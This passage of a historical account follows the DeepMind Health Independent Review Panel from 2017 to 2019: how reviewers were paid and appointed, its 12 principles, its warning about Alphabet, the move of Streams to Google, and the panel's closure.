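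This was a serious gap. The 2015 agreement covered far more than kidney alerts, and critics suspected that DeepMind had wanted so many records because of an interest in AI. DeepMind's purpose also mattered to the legal question, since a company that takes data for its own purposes looks more like a controller. The reviewers had access to DeepMind's staff for a year and could have asked them, but their chair instead gave the press a guess.

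In October 2017 medConfidential (2017) wrote to civil society members of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that DeepMind had helped to found. medConfidential complained that DeepMind still would not say plainly whether it had ever fed Royal Free data to an AI. It also quoted an application to the Health Research Authority in which DeepMind said it had the hospital's "full approval to conduct research on an anonymised copy of these data". A panel looking into DeepMind's plans would have wanted to discuss such an application, though it is not evidence that the research took place.

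### Expertise, and the case for the panel

Jon Baines's objection that the panel had no data protection specialist looks stronger after the report. The panel got a legal answer by hiring Wainman, but none of its members had the background to challenge that answer or identify missing questions. A specialist might have pointed out that the processor finding settled who was liable but not whether DeepMind had behaved well.

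The panel had supporters outside DeepMind. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society wanted other companies to copy the model, and told the Science Media Centre that the report would help them do so because it explained how the panel worked. Nicola Perrin, head of Understanding Patient Data, a group that promotes public discussion of health data, said the reviewers had "not been afraid to ask critical questions and to challenge". Both commented in the week of the ICO ruling, and neither addressed the panel's decision to leave the testing to the Royal Free.

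Some evidence also suggests that the reviewers had real freedom. Suleyman said he had written his page for the report before reading it, and the panel published criticisms that did not help a company trying to win over the NHS. Some of the panel's influence was private. DeepMind Health said it had already met many of the medical royal colleges because of the reviewers' earlier comments.

The reviewers had said that "uncritical cheerleaders" would deserve no trust. They were clearly willing to criticise on public engagement and the practical difficulties of Streams, but their treatment of the Royal Free transfer gave their critics substantial grounds for objection.

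Shah offered praise but also suggested that DeepMind fill future places on the panel through open applications. In its response to the report, DeepMind promised written terms that would cover recruitment.

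## New rules, new members and the end of the panel, July 2017 to 2019

The written terms also had to cover pay. The reviewers had said in their first report that unpaid service was unsustainable, and they said so again a year later, adding that the workload was becoming more complex.

### Paying the reviewers

In 2017, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel considered four options for paying its members. DeepMind could pay each member an honorarium for a set time commitment, as many public bodies do for their board members. A foundation interested in corporate transparency could pay them instead. The reviewers thought this would be more independent, but expected people to ask why a third party wanted to save DeepMind money. DeepMind could also give an agreed sum to charity for each member's work, but then only people who could afford to work unpaid could join. The last option was to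 carry on unpaid and accept the effects on recruitment and motivation.

They preferred the honorarium, and wanted members to be free to pass it on to an organisation or charity. This option tied them most directly to the company, and they made it conditional on fixed terms of office and a more independent appointments process. Their objection to a foundation seems weak, since the sums were small and a foundation might well have thought such an experiment worth paying for.

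It is not entirely clear who suggested the amount of the reviewers' payment. In their first report, the reviewers asked for a "modest honorarium" but named no figure. In its July 2017 response, DeepMind Health said it had agreed with them to peg the payment to the standard rate for a non-executive director in the NHS, then £6,157 a year, but did not say whose idea that was. In a later response, included in the panel's second report of June 2018, DeepMind attributed the proposal to the reviewers, which is consistent with its earlier account. An NHS rate was a sensible choice either way, because it avoided any appearance of haggling.

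Honoraria for nine reviewers came to £55,413 a year, £5,413 more than the panel's original budget. The chair was to receive an extra amount, which neither side specified. DeepMind must have intended to provide new money, roughly doubling its spending on the panel, because otherwise the panel could not have hired anyone. In return for the honorarium, DeepMind expected each reviewer to attend at least three of the four meetings a year.

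The honorarium was supposed to bring in people without large salaries. A payment of this size would matter more to them than to a venture capitalist or the editor of *The Lancet*, whom it was unlikely to sway.

### Appointments and publication

DeepMind kept much more control over appointments. Under the rules in the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's second report, the chair and a DeepMind representative would jointly nominate candidates, and DeepMind's Head of Applied AI, then Suleyman, would make the final decision.

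The reviewers had wanted payment to go together with more independent appointments. They got the payment, and the chair now had a say in who reached the shortlist, which was some improvement on 2016, when Suleyman had chosen all nine reviewers himself. But Suleyman, who headed the division they scrutinised, could still turn down any candidate, and the rules did not mention the open applications that Hetan Shah had suggested.

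The reviewers had also asked for staggered three-year terms, and DeepMind had agreed in July 2017. In the end, terms were for one year, though reviewers could serve up to three years and perhaps longer. A new reviewer might therefore still need the company's goodwill to stay on after a single report, and would now also lose a fee if not kept on.

DeepMind also asked the reviewers for at least five working days' notice, and a chance to respond, before they published anything about their findings outside the annual report. The request did not amount to a veto, and journalists routinely offer the subject of a story a right of reply, which can prevent mistakes. But a week is long enough for a company to argue its case in private or announce a remedy first, and the delay would have made it harder for reviewers to comment on a fast-moving story. Huppert had said in 2017 that the reviewers could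 speak to the press whenever they wished. The request referred to publishing, so it may not have covered interviews.

The panel agreed to all of this. It republished the pledge with its second report, but the report's list of appendices did not include the full terms of reference or a register of interests. The first report had included a register, and an updated one would have been more useful now that DeepMind was going to pay the reviewers.

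### New members and a departing chair

Bracken, Bromiley and Horton left the panel in 2018. Their replacements were David Lock QC, a senior barrister; Maxine Mackintosh of One HealthTech, a network that promotes diversity in health technology; and Jeremy Taylor of National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities. Lock's appointment gave the panel its own lawyer, which it had badly needed in its first year. But with Bromiley gone, the panel lost its specialist in human factors just as Streams was about to reach more hospitals.

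Huppert also stepped down as chair, under the reviewers' own two-year limit. The limit applied only to the chair, so he could have stayed on as an ordinary member. The Science Media Centre still listed him as chair for the press briefing on the second report, and his foreword described that report as his last as chair. Neither DeepMind nor the panel seems to have publicised a successor.

### The second report and its 12 principles

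The reviewers had spent much of their first year reacting to events. In their second report, they set out 12 principles of good behaviour for DeepMind Health and any other health technology company. The principles deliberately went further than the law. DeepMind agreed that the panel could use them to judge its work every year, including in new countries.

Some of the principles were standard for a company holding medical records, such as protecting privacy and keeping data secure. Others asked for more:

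- The company should obey the spirit as well as the letter of the law, including on tax.
- It should share evidence on whether its products work, and not exaggerate their benefits.
- It should encourage competition and build systems that other companies' software can connect to.
- It should not seek excessive profits from the public sector, and should let customers see its costs as far as possible.
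- Patients and hospitals whose data it learned from should get an appropriate share of the benefit.
- Staff should be able to raise concerns without fear.

The remaining four covered public engagement, safe design, transparency and employment practices.

DeepMind Health assessed itself against all 12 principles, and the panel printed the answers without grading them. Some were incomplete. The answer on obeying the law did not mention tax, and the one on employment did not mention the living wage, although the principle did. Each of the panel's own chapters listed the principles it covered, but none listed employment or the freedom of staff to raise concerns. This was the only annual report the panel produced using the principles.

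The report was largely favourable about DeepMind's progress. The reviewers said public engagement had changed more than any other area, though they criticised the lack of diversity in DeepMind's patient group and the use of shopping vouchers to pay its members. They thought the early data on Streams looked promising but would not judge its clinical value until a full evaluation appeared. They decided against a second security audit.

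The panel was less careful about the law. As the report went to press, the Royal Free's audit became public. Linklaters, the law firm that carried it out, considered the hospital's use of Streams lawful but recommended improvements. The panel wrote that this agreed with its own legal advice, but its lawyer, Peter Wainman, had advised on DeepMind's role and conduct in the earlier data sharing, which was a different question.

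### The warning about Alphabet

The most important part of the report concerned Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. The panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. Contracts and regulation would still apply, but many of the commitments the panel valued were voluntary. The panel therefore urged DeepMind Health to find a stronger way to secure its separation from Alphabet and from the rest of DeepMind.

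DeepMind Health's website promised that data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", but its breast-screening research was going to use Google's cloud. The images carried no identifying details, and the panel considered Google's cloud very secure. However, the panel worried that people might think DeepMind had already broken its promise, and it asked the company to explain in simple language what the promise meant.

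The panel also examined how DeepMind Health would make money, a subject it had put off in 2017. It saw no sign of a plan to sell patient data or use them for advertising, but could only list possibilities for what the plan was: profits from other countries, a better reputation for Alphabet, more customers for Google's other services, or altruism. The reviewers had discussed the matter with DeepMind in detail and said that the company had not settled some of these questions. The public would not otherwise have learned that a business with more than 100 staff had left them open.

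They recommended that DeepMind Health be open about its business model and specify what data could ever go to other parts of Alphabet. They also wanted it to look for ways to make its public commitments, including those with no legal force, reliable even after a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

King replied for DeepMind on 15 June 2018 that the company would share its ideas on the business model once they were further ahead, and would explore ways to explain the binding legal frameworks that governed its NHS partnerships. He wrote that hospitals remained in full control of the data. The panel had asked about promises that were not legally binding, but King answered by referring to binding contracts. His reply did not mention Alphabet.

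### The transfer to Google

Five months later the owners made such a decision. On 13 November 2018 Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The team would stay in London under King but become part of Google Health, a new unit led by the American health executive David Feinberg. DeepMind would keep its medical research. They wrote that they wanted Streams to become an "AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere", a much bigger ambition than the kidney alerts. They promised that patient data would stay under the hospitals' strict control, and did not mention the panel.

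CNBC's *Google Health unit absorbs DeepMind Health* (2018) cited sources who said that the panel would probably close as Google looked to take the app beyond Britain. The *Financial Times* also reported that it would close, in an article that BIIA reproduced as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data also halts independent*. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that the panel had been a governance structure for a UK entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for a global effort. Silicon UK, reporting DeepMind's confirmation, wrote more cautiously that the company would scrap the panel "at least in its current form".

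This explanation is only partly convincing. Most of the reviewers had made their careers in British medicine, politics or public services, and reviewing a worldwide product would have required people who knew other health systems. But the panel had written its principles with expansion in mind and said they should apply across the world. DeepMind could have added members from abroad or kept the existing panel for its NHS work, which was continuing.

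Huppert, whom the *Financial Times* called the panel's former chair, told the newspaper that hospitals still had strict control of people's data "and that won't change". Julia Powles, co-author of the 2017 study of the Royal Free deal, said that DeepMind had spent two years promising never to connect people's health data with Google. She said the promise had always been meaningless without a contract, "and now we have proof". Phil Booth of medConfidential said in IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* that the staff had promised not to give data to Google, so DeepMind's owners had given Google the staff, "data included".

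Huppert and the critics were addressing different issues. His confidence in November rested on the legal controls. The contracts did limit what Google could do with the records, and moving a team does not in itself link anyone's medical history to a Google account. But DeepMind had reassured the public by pointing to its distance from Google, which would largely disappear once the people handling the records worked for Google. The panel had identified this weakness in June, and Huppert's own report had said that legal controls were only part of the matter.

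On 22 November, a member of the House of Lords asked what the government had said to Google about the abolition of the panel. According to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2018), Lord O'Shaughnessy, the health minister, replied on 6 December that ministers would seek a full explanation, including how Google intended to replace the panel's function. He had already raised the issue with DeepMind.

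### The reviewers' complaints

In April 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that disagreements had troubled the panel before it closed. Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements* reproduces the story's headline and opening. "Another" referred to the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, an AI ethics board that Google had cancelled earlier that month after an outcry over some of its members. "Quietly" fairly describes the company's announcement, which did not mention the panel, but newspapers had been reporting the closure since November 2018.

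Besides the complaints about access and weak recommendations, Engadget's summary mentions reviewers' doubts about whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google. Those doubts are easy to believe, because the panel had raised the same issue in its 2018 report. King's reply to that report somewhat supports the complaint about weak recommendations, since he did not address the panel's recommendation about DeepMind's owners.

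The complaint about access is harder to assess. In 2017 the reviewers called DeepMind "very open" with them, and Huppert described their access as "almost unfettered". In his 2018 foreword he called it "broad", while DeepMind still called it "unrestricted" in its self-assessment in the same report. Huppert's change of wording may mean nothing, but it is consistent with what the *Wall Street Journal* reported.

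Engadget added that Google had talked in 2018 about restructuring the panel before apparently deciding to abolish it. That fits Silicon UK's cautious wording and suggests that the panel's fate was less settled in November than most headlines implied. Engadget also said the panel would publish a final report on the lessons it had learned, but it is unclear whether it did.

DeepMind confirmed on 18 September 2019 that its health team had joined Google. Medical Device Network reported after the move that Google had announced no plans for a similar panel.
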